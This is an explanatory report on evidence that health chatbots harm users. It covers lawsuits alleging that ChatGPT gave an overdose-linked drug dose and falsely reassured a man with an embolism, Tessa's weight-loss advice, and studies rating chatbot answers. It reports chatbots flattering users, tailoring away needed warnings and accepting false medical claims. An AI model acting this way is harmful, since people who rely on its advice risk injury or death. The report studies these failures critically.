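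His parents' lawyers have described the warnings inconsistently. One of them says in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* that ChatGPT did not give even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal. Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT's Advice Led to Son's Overdose Death* reports that the lawyers acknowledge some warnings in the complaint itself. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) recounts that a message from earlier in that conversation described mixing sedatives as "how people stop breathing". Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* quotes the narrower allegation that ChatGPT did not tell him "this recommended combination" would probably kill him. This allegation fits the logs better, because they contain a warning followed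 by a dose.

OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that ChatGPT's current safeguards are designed to identify distress and guide people to real-world help (*Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*).

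Publicity can make a case look more settled than it is. In January 2026, before the parents had sued, OECD's *California Teen Dies After ChatGPT Provides Drug Advice* (2026) relied on news articles to classify the death as harm that the AI system had directly led to. In February, Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order by a California judge, addressed the coordination of several earlier suits, which concerns how courts manage cases, not who is at fault. According to The Next Web, when Winters sued in July, courts had still not decided whether a chatbot in such a case is a defective product, a negligent adviser or a tool that the user misused.

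### Tessa and Google's summaries

The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people at risk of eating disorders. In May 2023, as the charity prepared to close its human-staffed helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell tried Tessa and published screenshots of its answers. Tessa had advised her to lose weight, count calories and keep a daily calorie deficit. Such advice is common for people who want to lose weight, but it can reinforce an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa offline within days and acknowledged that it might have given harmful information. Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder, recognised the danger. Nobody has documented an injury from Tessa's advice.

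Researchers built Tessa to give prewritten replies and tested it in a randomised trial, with good results. Cass, the company that ran it, later added a feature that generated new answers. The trial could not have detected mistakes that this feature introduced. A good trial result may mean little once a company changes the product.

Google's AI Overviews are search summaries rather than a health chatbot, but they can fail in similar ways. In January 2026 the *Guardian* found one that contained advice for people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Doctors recommend the opposite, according to Futurism's *Dangerous Advice*, and experts told the *Guardian* that following the summary could increase patients' risk of dying. Other summaries contained wrong information about cancer tests for women and about liver tests. The errors about liver tests could have led someone with serious liver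 disease to think they were healthy, according to Briefly's *Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm*.

The *Guardian* documented what Google's AI Overviews contained but not what any patient did after reading one. Google then turned off the summaries for certain medical queries (Stuff, 2026). It has also said that the summaries include advice to consult an expert when that is important. Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, disputes this and accuses Google of playing down the warnings. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026), but the ruling does not establish that any of the medical summaries injured a patient.

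### Patterns across the cases

In both lawsuits, ChatGPT gave a harmless explanation for a symptom that might have been dangerous. It dismissed Winters's groin tenderness and told Nelson that blurred vision was normal. False reassurance is especially harmful because it removes the reason to get a second opinion, whereas someone who goes to hospital unnecessarily will at least see someone who can correct the mistake.

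ChatGPT had recognised Nelson's Xanax overdose as an emergency and had warned him about mixing sedatives, so missing medical knowledge does not fully explain his case. It might well have answered correctly if a benchmark question had asked whether Xanax and kratom are dangerous together. But when Nelson asked for help with nausea, it treated the dangerous combination as something it could manage.

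Caution also seems to fade in long conversations, but the cases offer several possible reasons:

- *The model changed.* Nelson's early refusals came before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Winters used GPT-4o throughout, but OpenAI updated it several times during that period.
- *The conversation grew.* OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over a long exchange, according to SFGATE. The ten-hour conversation after Nelson's Xanax overdose fits this explanation best, because the advice became looser within a single exchange.
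- *The user changed the request.* When Nelson replaced a "high dose" of Xanax with a "moderate amount" in a question about cannabis, ChatGPT went from saying the mixture was unsafe to telling him how to try it.
- *Memory carried material forward.* By the time he died, Nelson's stored history was full, so his earlier conversations could influence new answers.

The plaintiffs also blame a design that flatters users. They quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission was about an update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, before the most serious events in either case. The admission makes the allegation plausible but does not explain the model's messages from June and July.

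Tailoring to the user's beliefs is most visible in Winters's case. ChatGPT's stored notes described him as "faith-centered", and its messages used religious language to encourage him. When he wanted to withdraw from other people, it told him that "even Jesus needed a garden". A religious tone could equally have helped persuade him to go to hospital. The complaint doesn't show whether his faith changed ChatGPT's recommendations or only their wording. One test would be to describe identical symptoms to the same model with and without the stored notes, but the version of ChatGPT he used is no longer available.

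Nelson's request not to hear about the dangers had a clearer effect. ChatGPT mentioned that the drugs could be depressing his nervous system, but in tailoring its answer to his request, it left out the information he most needed, which was that he might be in the early stages of a fatal overdose.

These patterns are good hypotheses, but the cases are not independent of each other. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent both Winters and the Nelson family, and they blame many of the same design features in their complaints. The cases may also overstate the danger of long conversations, because these leave more messages for lawyers and journalists to find. A single bad answer that keeps someone from seeking care may never attract attention.

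### What a case can prove

A case with a complete log can prove that a particular failure is possible. For example, one conversation in which ChatGPT gives a dose for a dangerous drug combination disproves the claim that its safeguards always prevent this. The log can also show how the failure happened, message by message, which gives developers a specific failure to reproduce and fix. Most of this evidence is missing when there is no log, as in the bromide case.

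Proving that the advice caused an injury is harder, because it requires judging what would have happened otherwise. With so many users, serious illness will often follow a chat by coincidence. Suppose 300 million people ask ChatGPT about their health each week, and one in 2,000 of them has a pulmonary embolism each year. About 2,900 of them would have one each week, even if every answer were perfect. That Winters used ChatGPT before falling ill would therefore prove almost nothing by itself. The argument that its advice harmed him depends on the content of the messages and on what he did after reading them.

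Cases outside health advice involve similar uncertainty. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient with new psychosis in the context of chatbot use. They note that it remains unclear to what extent such cases are new illness or a worsening of existing illness.

No collection of cases like these can show how often harm occurs. The number that becomes public depends on three quantities:

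known cases = number of uses × rate of harm × share of harms that become public

With 300 million users a week, there are about 15.6 billion weekly uses in a year, counting each person once a week. The figures below are invented, but they lead to the same number of known cases:

| Rate of serious harm | Harms in a year | Share that becomes public | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion weekly uses | 1.6 | All | 1.6 |
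| 1 in 10 million weekly uses | 1,560 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 |

The rate of harm in the second row is a thousand times higher, but counting news stories wouldn't reveal the difference. A few terrible cases therefore can't show whether chatbots are dangerous or safe on the whole. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that the missing quantities can't currently be measured from outside the platform, because harm leaves no record beyond it and users have no channel for reporting harm.

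Cases also become public months after the harm. Nelson's death became public after about seven months, and Winters sued a year after his embolism. By the time each lawsuit began, OpenAI could truthfully say that the model involved was no longer available. Newer models' higher HealthBench scores give some support to OpenAI's argument that they are safer. But the scores are weak evidence that OpenAI has fixed the failures in the two lawsuits, because those failures developed over many replies.

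### When a chatbot catches what others missed

Stories of chatbots that helped people need the same scrutiny. On television in December 2025, in a remark quoted by SFGATE, Altman described users who had put their symptoms into ChatGPT, learned which test to request and were now cured. The quoted remark includes no names, diagnoses, conversations or medical records. It is much weaker evidence than the bromide report, in which doctors at least confirmed the illness and measured the bromide.

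OpenAI's account of Ayrin Santoso's mother, who went to hospital after ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke, is more specific. But it can't show whether she would have gone anyway when her sight didn't return, or how much vision she would have lost by waiting.

Success stories also reach the public selectively, so counting grateful users would be as unreliable a way to judge health advice as counting lawsuits. A patient who recovers may thank the company, which can then publish the message. Someone who gets an unnecessary scan on a chatbot's advice may never learn that the advice was poor, and may even feel grateful that the scan found nothing.

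Some cases are hard to classify as either harm or benefit. A doctor writing for Johns Hopkins Medicine describes a patient whose chatbot had made a dramatic recommendation about a mildly abnormal test result. The advice lacked the necessary clinical context, but it led the patient to look at the result and raise it with the doctor. The doctor could correct the overreaction because the patient came in. If the chatbot had wrongly called a serious result harmless, the patient might have had no reason to mention it.

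## How often experts rate chatbot answers as wrong or unsafe

When researchers have experts rate a fixed set of answers from general chatbots, the share rated bad ranges from about 5% to 50%, mainly because the researchers asked different questions and defined "bad" differently. Public cases of injury can't provide a failure rate because nobody knows how many conversations they came from.

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots common health questions and had physicians grade the answers. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested models on cases that doctors had sent to specialists for advice. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* describes a study of five free chatbots that used questions designed to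 stress-test them. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* summarises a *Lancet Digital Health* paper in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues measured how often models accept false medical claims.

Two other teams counted features that aren't errors in themselves. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports how often chatbots link to businesses that sell treatments. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) counts medical disclaimers.

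| Study | Questions | Systems | Judges | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draelos and colleagues | 222 common searches, not meant to provoke errors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3, late 2024 | Physicians, one per question | Advice that could harm someone who followed it | 5% to 13.5% unsafe |
| Wu and colleagues (NOHARM) | 100 cases from doctors' consultations, plus 1,000 variants, not meant to provoke errors | 20 language models and 4 tools for clinicians, mid-2026 | 29 physicians rated possible actions, and an AI grader applied the ratings | Potential for severe harm from advising or omitting an action | 2.9% to 24.6% of cases |
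| BMJ Group | 50 questions by researchers, designed to push models towards misinformation | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, February 2025 | Two experts per subject | Answers that could plausibly lead to useless treatment or harm | 50% problematic, 20% highly so |
| Omar and colleagues | Hospital notes, social media posts and invented cases containing false claims | 20 models, published January 2026 | Scoring against claims known to be false | Going along with the claim | About one in three |
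| Simon Fraser University | Researchers' questions about stem cells for three conditions | Six chatbots, published November 2026 | Researchers, who classified the links | Links to for-profit providers | 23.4% of links |
| Sharma and colleagues | 500 common searches, not meant to provoke errors | Models released from 2022 to 2025, tested in early 2025 | Text search and manual review | An explicit statement that the AI isn't a medical professional | 26.3% of answers for 2022, 0.97% for 2025 |

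The results from 2024 and early 2025 are out of date, because OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT and newer models generally do better. In a test of clinical reasoning by Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 64% and GPT-5 scored 78%. GPT-5 is also more than a year old now, but NOHARM's rates are more recent. The trade publication PPC Land reported that GPT-5 made 14.5 severe errors per 100 cases in an earlier version of NOHARM. That figure isn't comparable with the newer percentages, because one case can contain several errors and Wu and colleagues have since changed the scoring.

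### How the choice of questions moves the rate

Draelos and colleagues came closest to ordinary use by pasting each question into the chatbot's public website without further instructions. They took short questions, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", from a search engine's suggestions because no company had released real chatbot questions. People may well tell a chatbot more than they type into a search box. The researchers chose only questions that ask for advice, since these carry the most risk, so the rates they found don't apply to every health question.

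One question, "How do I know if it's heartburn?", is close to Daniel's. The physician who marked GPT-4o's answer objected that it falsely reassured users that certain sensations were unlikely to come from the heart. All four chatbots gave acceptable answers to 80 of the 222 questions, and all four failed on nine, including what to do about bleeding in pregnancy. For the remaining 133, whether someone got an acceptable answer depended on which chatbot they used.

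The BMJ Group study had a different purpose. Its questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, where misinformation is common. Patient Safety Learning (2026) quotes the researchers describing the design as "adversarial-like". This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have overstated how common bad answers are. The study's figure of "half of all answers" is a poor estimate of what ordinary users receive.

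Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. Closed prompts, which often had one correct answer, produced far fewer, so a test using only closed prompts would probably have overstated the chatbots' reliability.

*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) shows that the choice of questions alone can change the share of answers flagged as critical more than fourfold, even with the same model, judges and threshold. One small model answered questions from three benchmarks, and a panel of five models, including the one that wrote the answers, judged every answer by the same rules. The judges flagged 13.4% of answers to US medical licensing questions as critical, 9.0% for an Indian entrance exam and 2.9% for questions about biomedical research. These are AI judgements of exam answers, so the percentages themselves mean little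 for patients.

One remedy is to report the rate for each kind of question separately. *Clinical Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (Bilgiç and Karacan, 2026) sorted 25 questions about haemorrhoids into basic questions, clinically significant situations and misleading statements before two surgeons rated the answers. Separate rates would show whether a high overall rate of wrong or unsafe answers comes only from the misleading statements or from the basic questions too.

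### Repeating a false claim

Omar and colleagues tested models with prompts that already contained a false claim. They used health myths from social media and real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted. They also used 300 scenarios that clinicians had approved, according to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*. Across 3.4 million prompts, the models accepted the false claim about a third of the time. The rate was 9% for casual social media language and 46% for discharge notes, according to Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*. One altered note recommended drinking cold milk every day for bleeding from the oesophagus.

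Omar suggests that models have learned to treat clinical language as a sign of authority. This is plausible, but the two press accounts describe the comparison differently, which affects how well it supports the explanation. Live Science describes the same claims in two styles, whereas Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes mistakes in notes and mistakes in social media conversations. If the claims differed, some may have been easier to recognise as false. The models became more sceptical when a prompt added a weak argument, such as an appeal to a senior doctor's 20 years of experience.

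This weakness matters more now that users can connect their medical records. But the 46% failure rate applies only when a model is given a false recommendation. If one real note in 1,000 contained a dangerous mistake, a model that accepted 46% of those mistakes would pass one on in about one note in 2,200.

### Potential harm is not harm

None of these researchers tracked what happened to patients. Draelos and colleagues called an answer "unsafe" if any part of it could harm someone who acted on it, and "problematic" if it fell below what a board-certified physician would write. They rated 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's as problematic, the broader of the two categories.

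When they asked what to do if a child swallows a penny, GPT-4o advised watching the child and calling the paediatrician. The physician faulted it for not checking that the object really was a penny, because a button battery can kill. This is a fair criticism, but the child comes to harm only if the parent has mistaken a battery for a coin and the paediatrician doesn't catch the mistake either. In rough terms:

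people harmed = answers × share unsafe × share of readers in danger × share who act on the advice × share whom nobody corrects

Draelos and colleagues estimate that 43 million people in the United States ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month. If each person asks one question a month and 5% of the answers are unsafe, they get about 2.2 million unsafe answers a month. If the danger applies to one reader in 100, half of those readers act on the advice, and half of those who act go uncorrected, about 5,400 people a month would come to harm. If the danger applied to one reader in 10,000, the figure would be 54. The shares of readers who are in danger, act on the advice and go uncorrected are invented, and we can't get real ones from studies that rate answers.

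The rate also depends on how serious a problem must be to count. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, raters coded 28 of 300 answers about painful nerve damage from diabetes (9.3%) as unsafe or potentially unsafe. They considered 10 of these minor, 12 moderate and 6 major, so counting only the major ones lowers the rate to 2%.

Reports about a study can also misstate its rating labels. BMJ Group says that 58% of Grok's answers were *highly* problematic. TagTeam's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* says that 58% were problematic to any degree, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. TagTeam's version is more likely to be correct, because BMJ Group also says that quality didn't differ significantly among the five chatbots.

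*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) cites a finding that more than a fifth of chatbot answers about common drugs could cause severe harm or death. However, the evaluators assessed only answers already considered risky, so the rate for all answers would be lower.

### What the answer leaves out

NOHARM is the most detailed attempt to measure omissions. Wu and colleagues started from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor describes a patient and a specialist replies from the records. They changed details to protect the patients and kept 100 cases in ten specialties. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic, and physicians helped merge them into 4,249 options. Three physicians then rated each option from 1 to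 9:

- At 7 to 9, a good answer recommends the action, and leaving it out is an error of omission.
- At 4 to 6, the benefit is uncertain, and neither choice counts as harmful.
- At 1 to 3, recommending the action is an error of commission.

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of a cancer drug and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed going ahead cautiously with extra medication. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer.

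Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potential for severe harm. The four tools for clinicians had the lowest rates, so the 2.9% figure may well be for a product the public doesn't use. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors.

Wu and colleagues also scored a policy of doing nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better than that. Doing nothing can only be an error of omission, so the other 63% of cases had no step whose omission counted as severe. The worst model's responses had the potential for severe harm in 24.6% of all cases. If four fifths of those came from omissions, the model missed a critical step in about 20 of every 37 cases that had one, a much worse record than the overall rate suggests.

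However, the grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. General models improved when the prompt asked for a complete plan, so part of the omission rate is due to prompts that didn't ask for one. Wu and colleagues say their rates are indicators for the selected cases, not rates of events in real care. The cases are also clinicians' descriptions of outpatients who puzzled them, which are very different from Daniel's message about heartburn.

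Other tests have found the same pattern. Draelos and colleagues found that 18% to 22% of answers lacked important information. The chatbots differed little on this measure, but Llama included false or outdated content more than three times as often as Claude. In *IatroBench* (2026), six models had mean scores of 0.79 to 2.28 for harm by omission and no higher than 0.61 for harm by commission. Anthropic's Opus did the main scoring and also received the lowest omission score, so the ranking of the models is less convincing than the overall pattern.

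A developer could reduce omissions by making a model warn everyone, but some of those warnings would be unnecessary. In a test of late-2026 models by the company Cortico, the six best missed about 2% of serious cases and sent 27% to 29% of benign ones to more urgent care than they needed.

### Why raters disagree

Physicians disagree about how much readers can be expected to know. GPT-4o suggested water, soup or herbal tea to loosen mucus in a child's throat. This is ordinary advice for a ten-year-old, but water can kill a young infant. One rater may think any parent knows that, while another remembers that infants have died this way. To cover more questions, Draelos and colleagues assigned each one to a single physician, so they couldn't measure this kind of disagreement. That physician rated all four answers to the question without knowing which chatbot had written them, so the comparison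 between chatbots is more reliable than the absolute rates.

When several experts rate the same answer, the number of severe errors depends on the rule for combining their ratings. Suppose that each of three physicians independently has an 80% chance of calling a certain error severe. All three will do so 51% of the time, at least two will 90% of the time, and at least one will 99% of the time. NOHARM uses the strictest rule, which requires all raters to agree, and this lowers its count of severe errors. Its raters' scores fell within three adjacent points on the scale for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, so they agreed well once they had a specific action to rate.

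Raters can agree much less when the category is vague. *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* reports low agreement between raters on which answers contained hallucinations (invented facts). It was therefore unclear whether answers with hallucinations also tended to give harmful advice.

AI judges also disagree with each other. In the test by Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, one judge scored factual harm at 0.4 times the panel's average, and another scored social harm, such as stereotyping, at twice the average. Taking the middle score reduces the effect of one unusual judge, but it can't correct an error that most of the judges share. There is better evidence for NOHARM's AI grader. On whether an answer covered an action, it agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with each other.

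Draelos and colleagues point out that HealthBench penalises only the unsafe statements that physicians listed beforehand, although there are countless ways to give bad advice. A physician who reads answers without a fixed list can object to anything, but such ratings are less consistent.

### Physicians and web search under the same rules

An error rate alone isn't enough to decide whether to use a chatbot. Draelos and colleagues have no data on how often physicians give unsafe answers, but they suggest the rate is probably far below 5%, because physicians know the patient and can see the records.

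Wu and colleagues gave 101 generalist physicians six NOHARM cases each: two with web search and reference works but no AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The same grader scored the plans. Physicians did better with access to AI than with only search and references. But even with GPT-5.4 they scored below the leading models working alone, partly because they left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them.

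These NOHARM results give little support to the claim that models are more dangerous than generalist doctors, but they don't show that models are safer for patients. The score rewards complete written plans, and doctors may not think of counselling and follow-up as part of their reply, even when the instructions ask for them. The physicians also couldn't examine patients or ask questions, and generalists usually refer such cases to a specialist because they find them difficult.

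For the public, the natural comparison is with a web search. Draelos and colleagues took their questions from a search engine but didn't rate the pages it would have returned. Etkin and Joralemon worry about chatbots' drug advice but say they aren't claiming it is less accurate than curated medical websites. Live Science reports that members of the public in a randomised trial made no better decisions with a chatbot than with an ordinary search, but that result also depends on how people use the answers.

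Chatbots that search the web can reproduce its commercial bias. The Simon Fraser researchers tested six chatbots in five cities with questions such as whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's disease. Their 540 queries returned 5,025 links. For-profit providers accounted for 53% of the links from Meta's Llama, 28% from Gemini, 24% from ChatGPT, 8% from DeepSeek, 4% from Claude and 0.8% from Grok.

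About 17% of the for-profit links led to clinics offering a behavioural therapy for autism rather than stem cells, although nobody had asked about that therapy. The researchers believe that these clinics had published pages on stem cells to attract search traffic. A link to a clinic doesn't make the answer wrong, and the university's account gives no error rate for the text. But parents who follow the link may find a sales page that exaggerates what the treatment can do. The wide gap between chatbots suggests that developers can reduce this risk.

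### The decline of disclaimers

If a model sometimes gives unsafe advice, a disclaimer that it isn't a doctor might encourage people to check what it says. Sharma and colleagues sent each model 500 common medical questions three times through its API. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none.

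Disclaimer rates clearly fell, but the baseline comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, so users didn't have consistent protection even then. The decline was also uneven across companies, since Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, still had a disclaimer rate of 57.2%.

The corresponding figures for medical images are less reliable. Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but a simple average of their results for the four 2025 models is about 10%. The results for one of those models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, range from 26% to 69% depending on the type of image.

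Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer. By their count, an answer telling Daniel to call an ambulance at once would have no disclaimer, but an answer recommending an antacid would have one if the chatbot also wrote that it was only an AI. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* uses a more informative five-point scale, from no disclaimer to urgent advice.

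Testing through the API also misses any notice that a company always displays in its app. Live Science notes that most chatbots carry a warning against relying on them for medical advice. Sharma and colleagues didn't test whether people who see a disclaimer are more likely to check the answer or see a doctor.

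## Whether people get good advice from a model that knows the answer

Researchers who study measurement argue that high test scores can fail to predict what happens in use because tests depend on assumptions, usually unstated, that the user will report every relevant fact in one clear message, pick out the correct advice from the reply and follow it. The first assumption fails for Daniel, who doesn't mention his aching arm.

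The main evidence for this view is a trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned people to use either a chatbot or their usual sources of help, and compared their decisions with doctors' answers. The *eClinicalMedicine* editorial took its contrast between 95% and 35% accuracy from this trial.

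### A trial with a control group

The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on which of five courses of action was best: self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. The scenarios also included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

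One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. All participants then chose a disposition and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Naming one condition from the doctors' list counted as correct. Each group supplied 600 responses.

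Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with the same two questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the chat with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names a relevant condition afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
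| Model alone picks the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If 33% of chatbot users named one, then about 46% of the control group did. The control group was also 1.57 times more likely to name a serious "red flag" condition.

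Part of the drop from 95% may come from how the researchers measured it. A model asked for relevant conditions can list many, and only one has to match, whereas participants wrote down only 1.33 conditions on average. But the control group, which had no chatbot, answered the same question and did better, so short lists alone are unlikely to explain why chatbot users did worse.

All four groups did about equally well on disposition, with 43% correct overall, compared with 20% expected from random guessing. The models averaged 56.3% on their own, so about 44% of participants would still have chosen wrongly if everyone had adopted the model's choice. The scoring was strict and treated all errors equally, so choosing an urgent appointment instead of a routine one counted as much as staying at home with a brain haemorrhage. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case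 was, and the chatbots did not significantly reduce that tendency.

In a public summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues write that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". That fairly describes the results for naming conditions but goes too far for dispositions, which matter more to someone like Daniel, who can call an ambulance without knowing the name of his illness. Groups of 600 responses are too small to rule out a benefit or a disadvantage of around five percentage points on disposition.

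### Where the right answer got lost

Participants didn't give the model all the relevant information, so relevant conditions came up in only about two thirds to three quarters of the chats, compared with over 90% when the model had the whole scenario. Participants' final answers then left out more of the correct information from the chats.

One reason is that the correct suggestion usually came with wrong ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants then wrote down, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. A doctor reading the same chat might have recognised the best suggestion, but the people who most need a chatbot's help are the least able to do that.

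To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

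The models also made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, they began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. In two others, they focused on a minor phrase, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model gave an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

Two participants with the brain haemorrhage scenario sent GPT-4o similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, a classic sign of a haemorrhage, which may partly explain what Bean and colleagues treat as an extreme case of inconsistency. The advice to the first was still dangerous, since the other symptoms can also mean meningitis. A follow-up question about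 how the headache started could have brought out the missing fact.

Some participants made the model's task harder by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One held back information to test the chatbot. Another justified a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some participants also succeeded, including one with kidney pain who steered Llama 3 away from a wrong interpretation and reached the right conclusion.

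Thirty conversations are enough to identify these problems but too few to estimate how common each one is. Readers can also interpret the same conversation differently. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two experts assessed 12 of the longest dialogues from the trial, and where a model had failed to reply, one interpreted this as a technical fault and the other as hostile behaviour.

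### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

If a cheaper test could have predicted these results, nobody would need to recruit 1,298 people. Bean and colleagues tried two.

The models first answered 236 multiple-choice questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. Their exam scores were higher than the scores of participants using them in 56 of 60 comparisons, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while participants using it scored under 20% on the scenario. Some of the exam scores are very rough, because only ten questions covered brain haemorrhage and only six covered tinnitus, where a single answer changes the score by 17 points. Still, the gap between exam scores and participants' results is too large and consistent to be due to noise.

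The second test replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge. It read the scenario, talked to one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the real participants' rates.

The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. Each scenario ran ten times with each chatbot, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, they got the disposition right either every time or never. Their results were also a poor guide to which scenarios real users would find hard. A regression coefficient of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between two scenarios in the simulation went with a 10-point difference among real users. The coefficients were between 0.20 and 0.33 for dispositions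 and between −0.17 and −0.01 for conditions, so the estimates for conditions showed no positive relationship. Each coefficient comes from only ten scenarios, with margins of error from 0.25 to 0.51, so a moderate relationship is still possible in some cases.

This was a simple simulation with an older model, and later simulations are more elaborate. *VeriSim* (2026) adds the kinds of noise that occur when patients describe their symptoms. With noisy patients, the score of Meditron-70B, an open medical model, fell from 78.4% to 62.8%, and the much smaller BioMistral-7B fell from 64.2% to 41.8%. Human evaluators rated the conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism. The more important test is whether models that do well with noisy simulated patients also do well with people, because a realistic conversation can still be a poor predictor of that.

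*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with people trained to play patients with respiratory problems. The models reproduced the clinical content well, but differed in conversational style, use of language and emotional expression. Reproducing the clinical content would be enough for teaching medical students to take a history, but it is less reassuring if the models are used to predict whether a frightened person will mention the symptom that matters. The people playing patients also knew what they were supposed to reveal, which real patients do not.

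### How much of the gap a better test could close

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) use the trial to ask which of these failures a better benchmark could detect. They divide a benchmark's assumptions into two groups according to the data needed to check them.

*Task assumptions* are about the conversation, such as that patients write the way doctors do or that one message is enough. Researchers can check these assumptions by collecting real conversations and testing the hypothesis that the benchmark's prompts and responses have the same distribution as the real ones. If the distributions differ, they can change the benchmark.

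*Outcome assumptions* are about what happens outside the conversation. A benchmark that scores the model's answer assumes that the user will follow it. One that scores a substitute measure, such as whether health workers like the advice, assumes that the measure tracks patients' health. Chats alone cannot confirm either assumption, because that requires data on what people decided and what happened afterward.

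The overall gap is then the sum of what each false assumption contributes:

performance in use − benchmark performance = Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃ + …

Each Γ is the change in performance when researchers drop one assumption. Raman and colleagues reanalysed the trial's data to estimate these changes for the task of naming a relevant condition. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| What counts | Correct | Points lost | Share of correct answers that survive the step |
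|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to a doctor's full description | 95% | | |
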